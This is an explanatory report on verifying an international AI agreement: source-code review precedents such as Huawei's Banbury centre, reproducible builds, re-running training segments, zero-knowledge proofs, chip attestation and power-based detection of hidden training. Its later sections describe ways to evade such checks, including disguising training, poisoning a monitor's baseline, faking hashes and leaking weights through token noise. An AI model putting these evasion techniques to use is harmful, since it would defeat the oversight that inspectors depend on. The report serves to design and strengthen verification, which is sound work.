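Governments have read foreign companies' source code since at least 2003, mostly because they wanted to use the software and feared that another state had hidden something in it. The companies agreed because they wanted the sale. A rival government would not be buying an AI company's product, so the company would probably show its code only if its own government had promised access and expected the same in return.

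### Windows, ArcSight and Kaspersky

Microsoft announced its Government Security Program on 14 January 2003 (Microsoft, 2003). Member governments could read the Windows source code free of charge, through a special viewing tool and under licence restrictions, and could visit the company's engineers. NATO and Atlas, a Russian state body acting for the government's communications agency, signed up at once. Redmond Channel Partner (2003) reported that Microsoft chose countries partly by their intellectual-property laws and found more than 60 eligible, but excluded those under American embargo, such as Cuba and Iraq.

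China joined six weeks later, and Bill Gates briefed President Jiang Zemin on the agreement the same day, according to Microsoft (2003). A lab for reading the source code opened in Beijing that September. Microsoft's *China Information Technology Security Certification Center Source Code Review Lab Opened* (2003) lists seven partners that could use it, including ministry research institutes and the security firm Topsec. Wu Shizhong, the head of the Chinese centre, said it was too early to tell whether Windows was safe, according to *Microsoft signs source code browsing agreement with China*.

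Russia's access expanded in 2010 to Windows 7, Office 2010 and a database program, according to The Moscow Times' *Microsoft Opens Windows for FSB*. Atlas and the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, could also share their conclusions with other Russian agencies, Network Computing reported.

Microsoft's *Transparency Centers* describes small reading rooms with a private network of one rack of servers and eight computers. Visits last between one day and two weeks. Visitors may bring their own tools if Microsoft approves them, and can compile parts of the code to compare the result with the software Microsoft ships. Microsoft says agencies usually have to read the code remotely before they visit. In September 2025 the company listed five centres, including one in China. By February 2026, Microsoft's *Government Security Program* mentioned four, without naming them, and more than 100 participating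 agencies.

Little is publicly known about what these readers found. When the Beijing centre opened in 2016, Fortune (2016) raised the concern that China could copy the technology or use it to improve its spying. According to a 2009 American diplomatic cable later published by WikiLeaks, Topsec had once employed a well-known hacker. There is no known public evidence that either Russia or China used the Windows code in an attack.

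The ArcSight case caused more alarm because the software helped protect American military networks. ArcSight, then owned by Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), collects records from computers across a network and warns analysts of possible attacks. In 2016 a Russian company, Echelon, reviewed ArcSight's source code for FSTEC, a Russian defence agency, so that HPE could sell the product to Russia's public sector. Fortune's *HP Enterprise Let Russia Scrutinize Cyberdefense System Used by Pentagon* (2017), a Reuters investigation, revealed Echelon's review.

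HPE said that Echelon worked under close supervision at an HPE site outside Russia, that no code left the building, and that the review found no backdoors. Schneier wrote in *HP Shared ArcSight Source Code with Russians* that Russia received a copy, which conflicts with HPE's account. Even without a copy, an expert could remember a flaw. Six former American intelligence officials and others told Reuters that the review could help Moscow find weaknesses and blind the Pentagon to an attack. Echelon's president said he had to report flaws to the Russian government, but did so only after telling the developer and getting its permission.

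Reuters found no one who knew of an attack made possible by the review. Alan Paller, who founded a security training institute, pointed out that a hacker would have to get past other defences before exploiting a flaw in ArcSight. HPE had not told the Pentagon's network agency about the review, and the agency had not required a code review of its own before buying the product. Congress responded in 2018 with a law requiring the Pentagon's software suppliers to disclose certain reviews by foreign governments.

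In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove products made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, arguing that the Russian state could exploit the products' deep access to computers with or without the company's help. To win back trust, Kaspersky opened a transparency centre in Zurich in 2018 and later added others around the world. Customers and officials can examine its source code, updates and detection rules there under supervision, and can rebuild a program to compare it with the released version. No visitor is known to have reported a backdoor.

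The centres did not change American policy. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States, although the company had offered to let a third party verify its products. Antivirus software updates itself frequently, so a visitor who reads the current code cannot rule out that the Russian government will later order a change. An AI developer can also change its software the day after an inspection.

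### From source code to a working program

Before a computer can run source code, a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, a file of machine instructions that people find very hard to read. A company could therefore show inspectors clean source code and install a binary made from different code.

A reproducible build lets inspectors check that the installed program came from the source code they read. The company records the exact source code, the compiler version and every setting. Inspectors use these to compile the program on a clean machine, then calculate a hash of the result, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file changes. If the hash matches that of the installed program, the two programs are the same. The check can still fail if the compiler adds hidden code.

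Ordinary builds often fail this test for innocent reasons. A compiler may insert the time of day or the name of a folder into the binary, or process files in a different order each time. Engineers have to remove every such difference, as volunteers have done for most of the packages in Debian, a free operating system. The 2024 backdoor in the xz compression program shows why this work matters, because part of the backdoor was in the package people downloaded but missing from the public source code.

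A compiler can also secretly add a backdoor to a program whose source code is clean, as the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in 1984. Two rivals would do best to build each program with two compilers from independent suppliers and test whether the results behave the same way.

### Eight years of reading Huawei's code

Britain has the best-documented experience of this problem. In November 2010 the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. The centre's staff examined the equipment Huawei sold to British networks. They worked for Huawei, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) directed their work, and they needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers. Verdict reported that the minister Oliver Dowden said Huawei owned the centre to protect its intellectual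 property.

An oversight board supervised the centre from 2014. The head of the NCSC chaired it, with a Huawei executive as deputy. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked each year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering. When the centre moved to a new building in 2018, British officials had to approve the building's security, and Huawei had to accept it as a safe place to keep all its source code.

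The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* records that 38 people evaluated 39 products in a year, up from 27 products the year before, and reported several hundred flaws and other issues to British network operators. Many were basic, such as default passwords and weak encryption. The NCSC blamed poor engineering, which any attacker could exploit, and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the problems.

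After eight years, the centre still could not be sure that the code it read was the code running in British networks. It tried to confirm the match for four products. Huawei produced a repeatable build for one, but British operators could not install that version because it depended on other software their networks lacked. Work on the other three ran late.

The centre traced the problem to the way Huawei built its software. Build machines contained leftovers from earlier projects. Some tools could turn the same source code into different binaries, and components with the same version number differed significantly. British officials had first demanded better record-keeping in 2010, and Huawei had rejected a 2016 report from the centre that described many of these faults. Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* concluded that Huawei could show reviewers a clean version and install another with a backdoor,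 though the board did not accuse Huawei of doing so.

Huawei later made progress. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*, the company supplied eight builds in 2020 that the centre could link to their source code, and promised the same for all the network products it sold in Britain from that December. It also fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported that year, but the overall quality of its software had not improved. The 2019 report had already warned that reliably linking source code to a binary does not show whether the program is secure.

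American sanctions disrupted the arrangement. The United States put Huawei's British company, including the centre, on its trade blacklist in 2019, and in November 2020 the centre moved to a new company to keep working. The NCSC also feared that tighter American rules would prevent it from vouching for some future products. In 2022 the government legally required operators to remove Huawei from public 5G networks by the end of 2027, according to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). The board's annual reports have not been published since 2021, Total Telecom reported. The government has since replaced the board with internal arrangements, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

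The Huawei centre is the best precedent for code review between countries that distrust each other, since it found flaws and got many of them fixed. But Britain was a customer and could threaten to buy elsewhere. It also had vetted specialists working all year on code held in its own territory, and no AI developer is likely to give a rival that much access.

### What an AI company's code contains

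An AI company's source code has several parts, which differ in what they can prove and what they give away.

| Part of the code | What a reader could confirm | What a competitor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Data processing | Whether a filter removes agreed material, such as instructions for making pathogens | Where the data comes from and how the company cleans and mixes it |
| Training | Which methods the company uses and how it counts computing power | Methods that would improve the competitor's own models |
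| Evaluation | Which tests run, how the software scores them, and whether a failure blocks release | Test questions and ways of getting the best performance from a model |
| Serving (running the model for users) | Whether every request passes through the safety filter | Ways to run a model faster and more cheaply |
| Access control | Whether copying the weights requires two people's approval | Which accounts and systems to attack |
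| Monitoring | Whether the system records an agent's actions and alerts staff | Which actions do not trigger an alarm |

Readers also need each part's settings, because a company may have an excellent safety filter and a one-line setting that switches it off for certain customers.

None of these parts shows how a trained model will behave. The code that defines and trains a language model can be short. nanoGPT, a teaching program by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, does this mainly in two files of about 300 lines each, and can reproduce the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2. The same code can produce a model that writes imitation Shakespeare or one that writes computer programs, depending on the training text. An inspector who understood every line would know how the model learns, but would still have to test the trained model to find out how it behaves.

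With access to the weights, inspectors could run the model without its filters, train it further to see which abilities emerge, and study its internal workings, which researchers can only partly interpret. If the developer kept the weights closed, its own staff would have to run the tests while inspectors watched. Either way, a model may contain hidden behaviour that neither the code nor ordinary testing reveals.

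Reproducible builds are of limited help with weights. An inspector could rerun the training code on the same data and compare the results, but that would cost as much as the original training run. The weights would also differ slightly, because thousands of chips would add numbers in different orders. Inspectors therefore need other methods to link a running model to the code they have read.

### A review in six steps

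*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes code review among the tasks of inspectors who visit AI developers. The inspectors would also interview staff and check that the company had carried out its promised tests and safeguards. A company could cheat by concealing code or by moving the work to an organisation not registered as an AI developer. Concealing code is easier to guard against, though success depends heavily on how the two sides arrange the visit.

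The two states should first agree on one question that the experts can answer by reading the code. It should be narrower than "Is this model safe?" For example, they could ask whether the company's release software blocks a model that has failed its cyberattack test unless two named officers approve an exception.

The second step is to select the files. Before the readers arrive, the company gives them an index of the release system with a hash of every file, so it cannot replace one later without their noticing. Choosing files at random works less well than choosing rooms at random in a data centre. If one file out of 400 contains a way around the block, readers who open 60 at random have a 15 per cent chance of finding it. They should instead follow the decision from the test result to the release, reading every file it passes through, and then pick a few more themselves. The company can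 cover unrelated passages under the rules of managed access.

Third, the readers work in an isolated room like the one described earlier, where they also build the program from the files they have read. The time available limits how much they can read. If each reads 300 lines an hour for six hours a day, six readers would cover about 108,000 lines in ten working days. They could read a release system of 20,000 lines in less than two days, but would need more than four months for a million lines.

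The fourth step is to let the readers request tests. They might ask the company's staff to enter a false failing score in a copy of the release system, then try to release the model with one approval instead of two. Such a test can show in minutes what might take days to work out from the code, and it reveals less about the code. The staff would type the commands while the readers watched.

Fifth, the two sides release only the findings they agreed to release. The report would contain no code. It would state the question, the file hashes and the readers' conclusion, which could be that the code was not enough to answer the question.

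Security flaws need a separate rule, since the readers will probably find some. Readers should report a flaw to the developer at once and tell nobody else until it is repaired. Their own governments may not allow this. Microsoft has reportedly stopped giving sample attack code to firms in countries, including China, that require them to report flaws to the government (Paganini, 2025, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*). The move followed a suspected leak from a programme separate from Microsoft's source-code reviews. Chinese rules from 2021 also bar people from sharing information about undisclosed flaws with foreigners other than the product's supplier. Chinese readers could therefore warn an American developer, but perhaps not the American members of a joint inspectorate. The developer should assume that a rival government will learn of any serious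 flaw its readers find, and repair it quickly.

The last step is settling disputes. If the company refused to show a file, an engineer from a third country, acceptable to both sides, might read it alone and answer yes or no. The company would keep a sealed copy of the file until the engineer read it. If the two sides still disagreed after ten days, the report would list the matter as unsettled.

### Export, secrecy and trade law

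Both governments would have to clear legal obstacles before experts could read the code. The US Export Administration Regulations treat showing controlled source code to a foreign citizen as an export to that person's country, even if it happens inside the United States. US permanent residents are an exception. Visual inspection alone can count as an export, so a guarded reading room does not avoid the rule.

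Whether the company needs a licence depends on the code and the reader. The regulations exempt most published code, and much ordinary commercial software can go to civilian recipients without a licence. Tighter rules apply to encryption code, and to almost any unpublished American code if the reader works for an organisation on the trade blacklist, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Separate arms-export rules cover software designed for weapons, and the State Department normally refuses such exports to China.

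The rules for AI models themselves have been less stable. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration said in May that it would rescind the rule, but MacCarthy describes officials using export controls on models again by 2026. An agreement should therefore come with a written licence for named readers and files. American export rules offer a partial precedent, as they already make an exception for equipment used by the IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors.

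Under the 2018 disclosure law, an AI developer that sells to the Pentagon might have to report that Chinese officials had read its code, and could lose contracts as a result. The US government would have to assure companies that a review it had requested would not count against them.

Chinese law poses similar problems. The Export Control Law of 2020 covers the transfer of controlled items to foreigners, and a separate catalogue lists restricted technologies, which developers need a licence to export. China added several AI technologies to that catalogue in August 2020, while the US government was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok.

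China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to get official approval before giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies, and "important data" must pass a security assessment before it leaves the country. Remote access from abroad can count as a transfer out of the country. Rules from March 2024 exempt some data used in trade and academic cooperation if it contains no personal or important data. Safety code without user records would be much easier to clear than training data.

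Secrecy law may worry Chinese engineers more, because they could be prosecuted personally. China broadened its anti-espionage law in 2023 to cover more documents and data related to national security, and revised its state secrets law in 2024. Before answering an American inspector's question, an engineer would want written permission from every agency that might later object.

Trade treaties limit what governments can demand from foreign companies. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement of 2020 bars its members from requiring source code as a condition of selling software, but lets regulators demand it for a specific investigation or inspection. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact, has a narrower clause. China does not belong to the first treaty, and neither China nor the United States had joined the second by the end of 2025. The trade deal the two countries signed in January 2020 forbids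 pressing companies to hand over technology in return for market access. Because these clauses concern disclosure as a condition of entering a market, they would largely not apply to a review to which each government commits its own companies.

US law protects trade secrets as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret, so a confidential review need not end that protection. Getting compensation after a leak is harder, because an inspector working for a foreign state may be immune from lawsuits. The US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets companies claim damages from the US government for harm that inspectors cause, and an AI agreement should include the same right. The agreement could also bar experts who read the code from working on competing software for a year or two, though neither side could easily check that the other had enforced this.

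### The whole program or only the safety code

Inspectors have good reasons to want to see everything. A company that chooses which files to show can leave out an important one, and reading the safety code proves little if another program can bypass it. Some promises are also about the training itself, and inspectors cannot verify those from monitoring code.

But full access takes months and exposes the company's training methods. Wasil and colleagues, who compared security agreements, expect nations to allow transparency about AI in proportion to the risks they perceive. Neither government yet regards AI as dangerous enough to justify opening its companies' training code to the other.

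Letting a rival's experts read only the safety and monitoring code is a compromise that protects most commercial secrets, but they could learn from that code how to avoid setting off an AI company's alarms. Critics feared the same about ArcSight, which was also monitoring software.

The company can reduce this danger by separating the rules from the code that applies them. The rival's experts would see the code that records every action, alerts staff and prevents anyone from switching the monitoring off alone. They would not see the list of suspicious actions or the thresholds for an alert. To check that the list was not empty, they could ask staff to carry out a few obviously forbidden actions and see whether the system sent alerts.

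The release system's code is a better place to start than the monitoring code, because knowing how a company blocks a failed model is of little use to a thief. Experts could read the access-control code once the company had tested its defences against someone who had read that code. Training code should stay closed unless inspectors need it to check an agreed limit.

Any approval will soon be out of date, since developers change their code every day. The NCSC wanted each relevant Huawei product evaluated at least every two years, which would be far too slow for AI. After the first review, the company could send the readers a hash of each new version and show them only the lines that had changed. If 2 per cent of a 20,000-line release system changed in a week, one person could read the 400 changed lines in about 80 minutes.

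## Checking that the declared model is the one in use

Inspectors who have read a company's release code and watched its model pass every agreed test still need to know whether the company is using that model. A reproducible build is little help with weights, so inspectors need other evidence, which they must get without taking a copy of the model.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides inspectors' work into two tasks. They check that the computing a developer declared took place as described, and that the developer did no other large-scale computing. A company can help with the first task by handing over records, but these help much less with the second, because a company hiding a training run will leave it out.

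### Confirming a warhead without seeing inside it

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. Under New START, they could confirm that an object was not nuclear, but not that a declared warhead was real. This would matter more under a treaty that required states to dismantle warheads, since a state could hand over dummies and keep the real ones.

A good radiation detector can identify a warhead, but it also reveals secrets. In July 1989, the Soviet Union let American scientists place one next to a cruise missile on the Soviet cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea. The gamma rays showed that the warhead contained uranium and plutonium, and an analyst with detailed readings like these can start to work out a weapon's design.

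Engineers therefore developed information barriers, which measure something secret and reveal only an agreed answer. The detector and a small computer sit in a sealed box. The computer compares the reading with agreed thresholds, such as a minimum mass of weapons-grade plutonium, and turns on a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. In August 2000, American engineers at Los Alamos showed Russian officials a version that measured a real plutonium weapon component. Russian engineers demonstrated their own at Sarov in 2009. Britain and Norway built another together and tested it with radioactive cobalt in place of a warhead.

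Threshold tests are fairly easy to fool, because any large enough lump of the right plutonium passes. A stricter test compares the object with a genuine warhead, but someone has to store the warhead's secret measurements. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid this in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). They would fire neutrons through the object into detectors that form a bubble when a neutron hits them.

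Suppose, using invented numbers, that a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 300 bubbles in one detector. The host secretly puts 700 bubbles in that detector beforehand, and chooses the starting count in every other detector so that a genuine warhead brings each total to 1,000. Inspectors who count 1,000 everywhere learn that the object matches a genuine warhead, but nothing about its shape. If a dummy let through enough neutrons to make 400 bubbles in the first detector, they would count 1,100 there.

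A cheating host could put in only 600 bubbles for the dummy. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors decide at random which set to use on the object and which on a genuine warhead, perhaps one picked from a deployed missile. A cheating host escapes detection in each round only if the inspectors choose the pairing the host prepared for. After five rounds, the chance of escaping is 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent.

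The 2014 work relied on computer simulations. Two years later, Glaser, Goldston and colleagues demonstrated the method on patterns of steel and aluminium cubes. No treaty has adopted either this method or an information barrier to confirm that warheads are genuine.

AI models are in one respect easier to compare than warheads, because copies of a weight file are identical, whereas even warheads of the same type differ slightly. But a company can replace the model on a server in minutes, so inspectors who find a match during a visit learn little about which model will be running the next day.

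### A fingerprint for the weights

The comparison starts with a hash, the short fingerprint described earlier for source code. Before the tests, the company's staff calculate the hash of the weight file while the inspectors watch. The inspectors can take the hash home, because nobody can work out the weights from it.

Matching hashes show that two files are the same, but not which file a server is using or how the company produced the weights. A mismatch can also be innocent, because developers update their models and often compress them to make them cheaper to run. The company would therefore have to register a hash for every version it uses, along with the tests that version has passed.

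Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches: oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Each can help check whether the model running in the data centre matches the registered hash. The approaches overlap, and a serious agreement would probably need methods from all three.

### Oversight

In the oversight approach, people do most of the checking. Inspectors could return without much warning, choose some servers at random, and ask staff to calculate the hash of the weights on each. But the company controls the servers, and a dishonest company could program them to display the registered hash no matter which model they were running.

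A tester can also send ordinary questions to the public service and compare the answers with those of the inspected model. This already works for open-weight models, because the tester can run their own copy. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies serving Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, matched a reference version only 61 to 72 per cent of the time on a rough measure of how the model used tools. For a closed model, the owner would have to run the reference copy under guard. Testing the public service also cannot show which model an army or a company's own researchers are using.

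Employees know about much that inspectors cannot see. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes whistleblower protections among its mechanisms, so that staff can confirm or contradict their employer's claims. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers whistleblower programmes and interviews ready to use, but says their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. Swapping a model might take only five people. If each had a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of a report would be less than 10 per cent, compared with 64 per cent if there were 50 accomplices.

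### Re-running part of the work

A developer can provide stronger evidence by keeping records that let someone else repeat its work. During training, it saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the data, settings and random numbers used in between. It sends the inspectors hashes of these records, so it can't rewrite them later without being detected. The inspectors then choose a segment, load the weights from its start, repeat the training, and compare the result with the weights saved at its end.

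The choice of segments has to be unpredictable, and neither side should control it. Each side can pick a secret number and send the other a hash of it. Once both have the hashes, they reveal the numbers and combine them to select the segments. As long as one side picked its number at random, the other cannot steer the result.

Suppose a training run has 10,000 recorded segments, some of them false. If a fraction *p* is false and inspectors re-run *k* segments, the chance of finding at least one false segment is approximately

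1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

With 100 false segments, *p* is 0.01, and inspectors who re-run 300 segments have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false one. The formula slightly understates the chance when inspectors re-run a large share of the segments, because they never pick the same one twice. The table allows for this.

| False segments out of 10,000 | Re-runs for a 95% chance of finding one | Share of the original computing |
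|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 300 | 3% |
| 10 | About 2,600 | 26% |
| 1 | 9,500 | 95% |

Inspectors can find widespread cheating by re-running a few segments, but they need many more re-runs to find a small amount. If the run lasted 100 days, ten segments would cover about two hours and 24 minutes, which could be long enough to train a hidden behaviour into a model. The figures also assume that a re-run always exposes a false segment. If it did so only half the time, inspectors would need about 600 re-runs to find one of 100 false segments. Re-running segments will not reveal a second training run at a site the company never declared.

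A model's computation is hard to repeat exactly because rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers, which varies with the type of chip and what else it is processing. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model answered the same question 1,000 times, with its random choices switched off, and gave 80 different answers. Inspectors therefore have to allow some difference, and a cheat can try to stay within it. *OVIG* (2026) sets the allowance for training by measuring how much honest runs differ. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rates this kind of proof of training as needing research and development.

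Methods for checking a model's answers are more developed. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the software adds random numbers to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. In the method that Karvonen and colleagues tested, the company and the inspectors use the same random numbers, so the same model should nearly always give them the same token. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched. Where they differed, the inspectors measured how much lower the company's token scored than their own. From 300 tokens of output, they could distinguish a model from a heavily compressed version almost perfectly.

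Only the inspectors have to do extra computing for this test, and checking a finished answer is faster than writing one because the model can process all the tokens at once. A small change in one model's randomness setting was harder to distinguish from ordinary rounding differences when the honest servers used two types of chip.

Both kinds of re-running need the weights, and checking training also needs the code and data. A company will not send these to a rival's laboratory, so the re-runs would have to take place on a closed cluster that both sides guard and that releases only "match" or "no match". The cluster would be an information barrier, like the sealed box with two lights.

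### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Lawfare applies the idea to a treaty between the United States and China, in which one government would run an agreed program on its private data and show the other only the result, in a form the other could verify. The warhead method does this physically, with neutrons and bubbles, but AI requires a mathematical method.

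The company first publishes a commitment to its weights, a fingerprint that it can later use to prove facts about them. It then rewrites the model's calculation as a very long list of equations. The inspectors, or a procedure that stands in for them, issue random challenges that a false calculation would almost certainly fail. If the proof passes, the answer came from the committed weights, and the inspectors have seen none of them. This method doesn't require a shared cluster, as re-running does, or trust in the chip's manufacturer, as a signed report from a chip does.

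Checking a proof takes between a few milliseconds and a few seconds, but producing one takes much longer, as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) shows by comparing the systems available so far. One system, zkLLM, takes 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion weights processed 2,048 tokens correctly. Proving a single step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving 10,000 steps one after another would take between two weeks and a month. If the same ratio applied to a three-month frontier training run, the proof would take almost 250 years on the same machines.

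The time needed to prove answers is falling quickly. *Sable* (2026), a system published in November, is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per weight and token. For a model with 32 billion weights, it would take about 0.015 to 0.024 seconds per token, or four to seven hours for a million tokens. Part of the gain comes from a faster chip, and *Sable* does not yet hide the weights, the feature rivals would need most. Xia and colleagues also list a company's claim to prove 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights, but it comes from a blog post that no independent reviewer has checked.

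Methods that need less computation prove less. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes an audit in which the company proves that the model it has committed to reaches a claimed score on text the auditor has chosen. For a model with 13 billion weights and a 512-token text, the main part of the proof takes 131 seconds, and committing to the weights takes roughly another half an hour. These times do not depend on how long the training lasted, but the proof does not show how the company trained the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the company commits to every intermediate number and reveals only a few that the checker picks at random. This reduces the time from minutes to milliseconds, but the assurance is statistical.

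Dong, writing for Tsinghua University, wants tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did, and wants someone besides the developer to hold them too. The resource requirements reported by Xia and colleagues at Shenzhen University suggest that mathematical proofs can support part of this plan now, mainly for smaller models and selected answers. But a proof covers only the answers a company chooses to prove, so an army that used another model would not submit that model's answers.

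### Chips, cables and power lines

The infrastructure approach collects evidence from the data centre itself. One method, attestation, uses a secret key that the manufacturer builds into each chip. When the machine starts, the hardware calculates a hash of the software it loads and uses this key to sign a report containing the hash. Inspectors check the signature against the manufacturer's published records. If the software then loads only weights with a registered hash, the report is also evidence that the machine is running the inspected model.

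Some recent Nvidia chips include this technology. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers it ready for low-sensitivity calculations on a limited scale. Extremely sensitive calculations would need large investments in data-centre security. Researchers have found weaknesses in the hardware that performs attestation, and *OVIG* calls it an "important but incomplete trust boundary".

Another method is to record the data entering and leaving a data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose placing a device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. The device would send inspectors a hash of each piece of traffic, while the company stored the traffic itself. The inspectors could later pick a hash and require the company to supply the matching data to a closed cluster, which would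 repeat the calculation. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 per cent of records were misreported, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one, however many records there were.

A company might hide the results of secret work in its traffic, so the device would also rewrite unused parts of each message and send messages on a fixed schedule. It could not remove everything. Because inspectors have to tolerate small differences when they repeat an answer, a dishonest operator could hide about a tenth of a bit in each token. A site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak

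200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

which is enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is the worst case, with every chip busy serving customers and the operator controlling all the answers. Software that makes the calculations exactly repeatable would close most of the gap.

A chip's power use is a third source of evidence. Training regularly pauses to update the model's weights, and the chip's current dips in a recognisable way. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, use and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not been trained on.

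The researchers then tried to disguise training in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. They tested software on each disguise after it had learned from the others, and it still caught three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. It caught the fourth, which mixed small updates into ordinary use, only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule that looked for the dip in current raised this to at least 98 per cent.

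Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current during permitted work and set the software to raise an alarm at anything different, so it needed no examples of cheating. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 GPU, the software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the samples that contained training. In a continuous test, it found all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

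That false-alarm rate would be unmanageable at a large site. If every chip behaved the same way, 100,000 chips would set off about 270,000 alarms a day. Inspectors could ignore single alarms and look for thousands of chips that change at once, since a large training run needs many chips to work together. But neither trial covered more than one chip.

An operator can also corrupt the recording of permitted work used to set the monitor's alarm threshold. Kimpson set the threshold from 340 five-second samples. When he added 18 samples of training (90 seconds), the monitor stopped detecting one form of hidden training entirely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Testing the monitor with a known training job did not reveal the problem, because the monitor still detected that job. Inspectors would have to control the chip while they made the recording.

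Chips also measure their own power use and temperature, so inspectors would not need to install probes. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used such readings from 152 kinds of work, 59 of which were disguised training. Kimpson reports that their method was 98 per cent accurate across nine types of chip, but only 43 per cent accurate against the hardest disguise. The larger problem is that the operator's own software reads the sensors and could replay old data. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tries to recognise training from the power use of a whole building, but has been tested only on simulated data.

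Power readings can show that a chip is training a model, but these trials did not test whether they can identify the model. The readings are most useful for an agreement that permits a site to run models but not to train them, or as a check on the site's accounts.

### Accounting for the chips

Inspectors can compare the work a site declares with the work its chips could have done, much as the IAEA compares a plant's records with its plutonium. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In 30 days it could perform about

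10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2,592,000 ≈ 10²⁵ operations

If the declared work adds up to 7 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the capacity is unaccounted for. The chips may have been idle, which power meters could confirm, or they may have been training another model.

The accounts are reliable only if the list of chips is complete. *Summary*, a 2026 outline of a longer study by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says inspectors could begin counting chips in data centres almost immediately. Future chips could also report roughly where they are by exchanging signals with several servers and measuring the delay, which grows with distance. However, a skilled attacker might extract a chip's secret key and fake the replies. MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than buildings, partly because a few companies control the chip supply. The limit on training proposed by Scher and colleagues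 relies on such tracking, because it could not work if either country had a large stock of chips the other did not know about.

### Who builds the instruments

Each side has reason to distrust an instrument that the other supplies. The host fears the instrument will leak secrets, and the inspectors fear it will report a match whatever it measures. Chips already raise such fears. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied having. Chinese inspectors are therefore unlikely to accept an attestation that depends on an American company's key, and American inspectors would object to a key from Huawei for the same reason.

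Even a simple power probe could leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that attackers have used physical signals of this kind to recover the structure and weights of AI models. A company should therefore not let inspectors take the raw readings away. A computer that both sides have examined could analyse them on site and report only whether they match the declared work.

Warhead specialists have several ways to deal with mutual suspicion. Britain and Norway designed their information barrier together so that both understood every part. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built another around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple II. The chip is simple enough to examine closely, and its designers could not have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later.

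Random selection is useful when the host builds the devices. Suppose the host delivers 20 identical devices, and the inspectors choose ten at random to take apart and use the other ten. If the host has tampered with five, the inspectors have a 98 per cent chance of opening at least one tampered device. If it has tampered with only one, the chance is 50 per cent, so inspectors should use several devices for each measurement.

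Taking an advanced AI chip apart is much less informative, because it has billions of transistors and a saboteur needs to alter very few. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey finding that no single method of checking chips during design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Publishing the design helps, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal to guard each AI chip with a small second processor based on open designs such as OpenTitan. But inspectors would still need to confirm that the factory had followed the published design.

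The network device that Cankaya and colleagues propose does not need a processor that both sides trust. Each side supplies some of the parts, and glass splitters in the cables copy the light to both, so each can check the other's parts without being able to interfere with them. The Chinese side could see that only hashes were leaving its data centre, for example, and the American side could see that the hashes were arriving unaltered. Both governments contribute to any random numbers the device needs, through the same exchange of secret numbers that would select training segments.

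Shih and colleagues also favour research on verification that both countries can trust. Joint work is risky because it teaches each side where the instruments are weak. The governments could limit this risk by building the simple parts together and letting each examine the finished device in its own laboratory.

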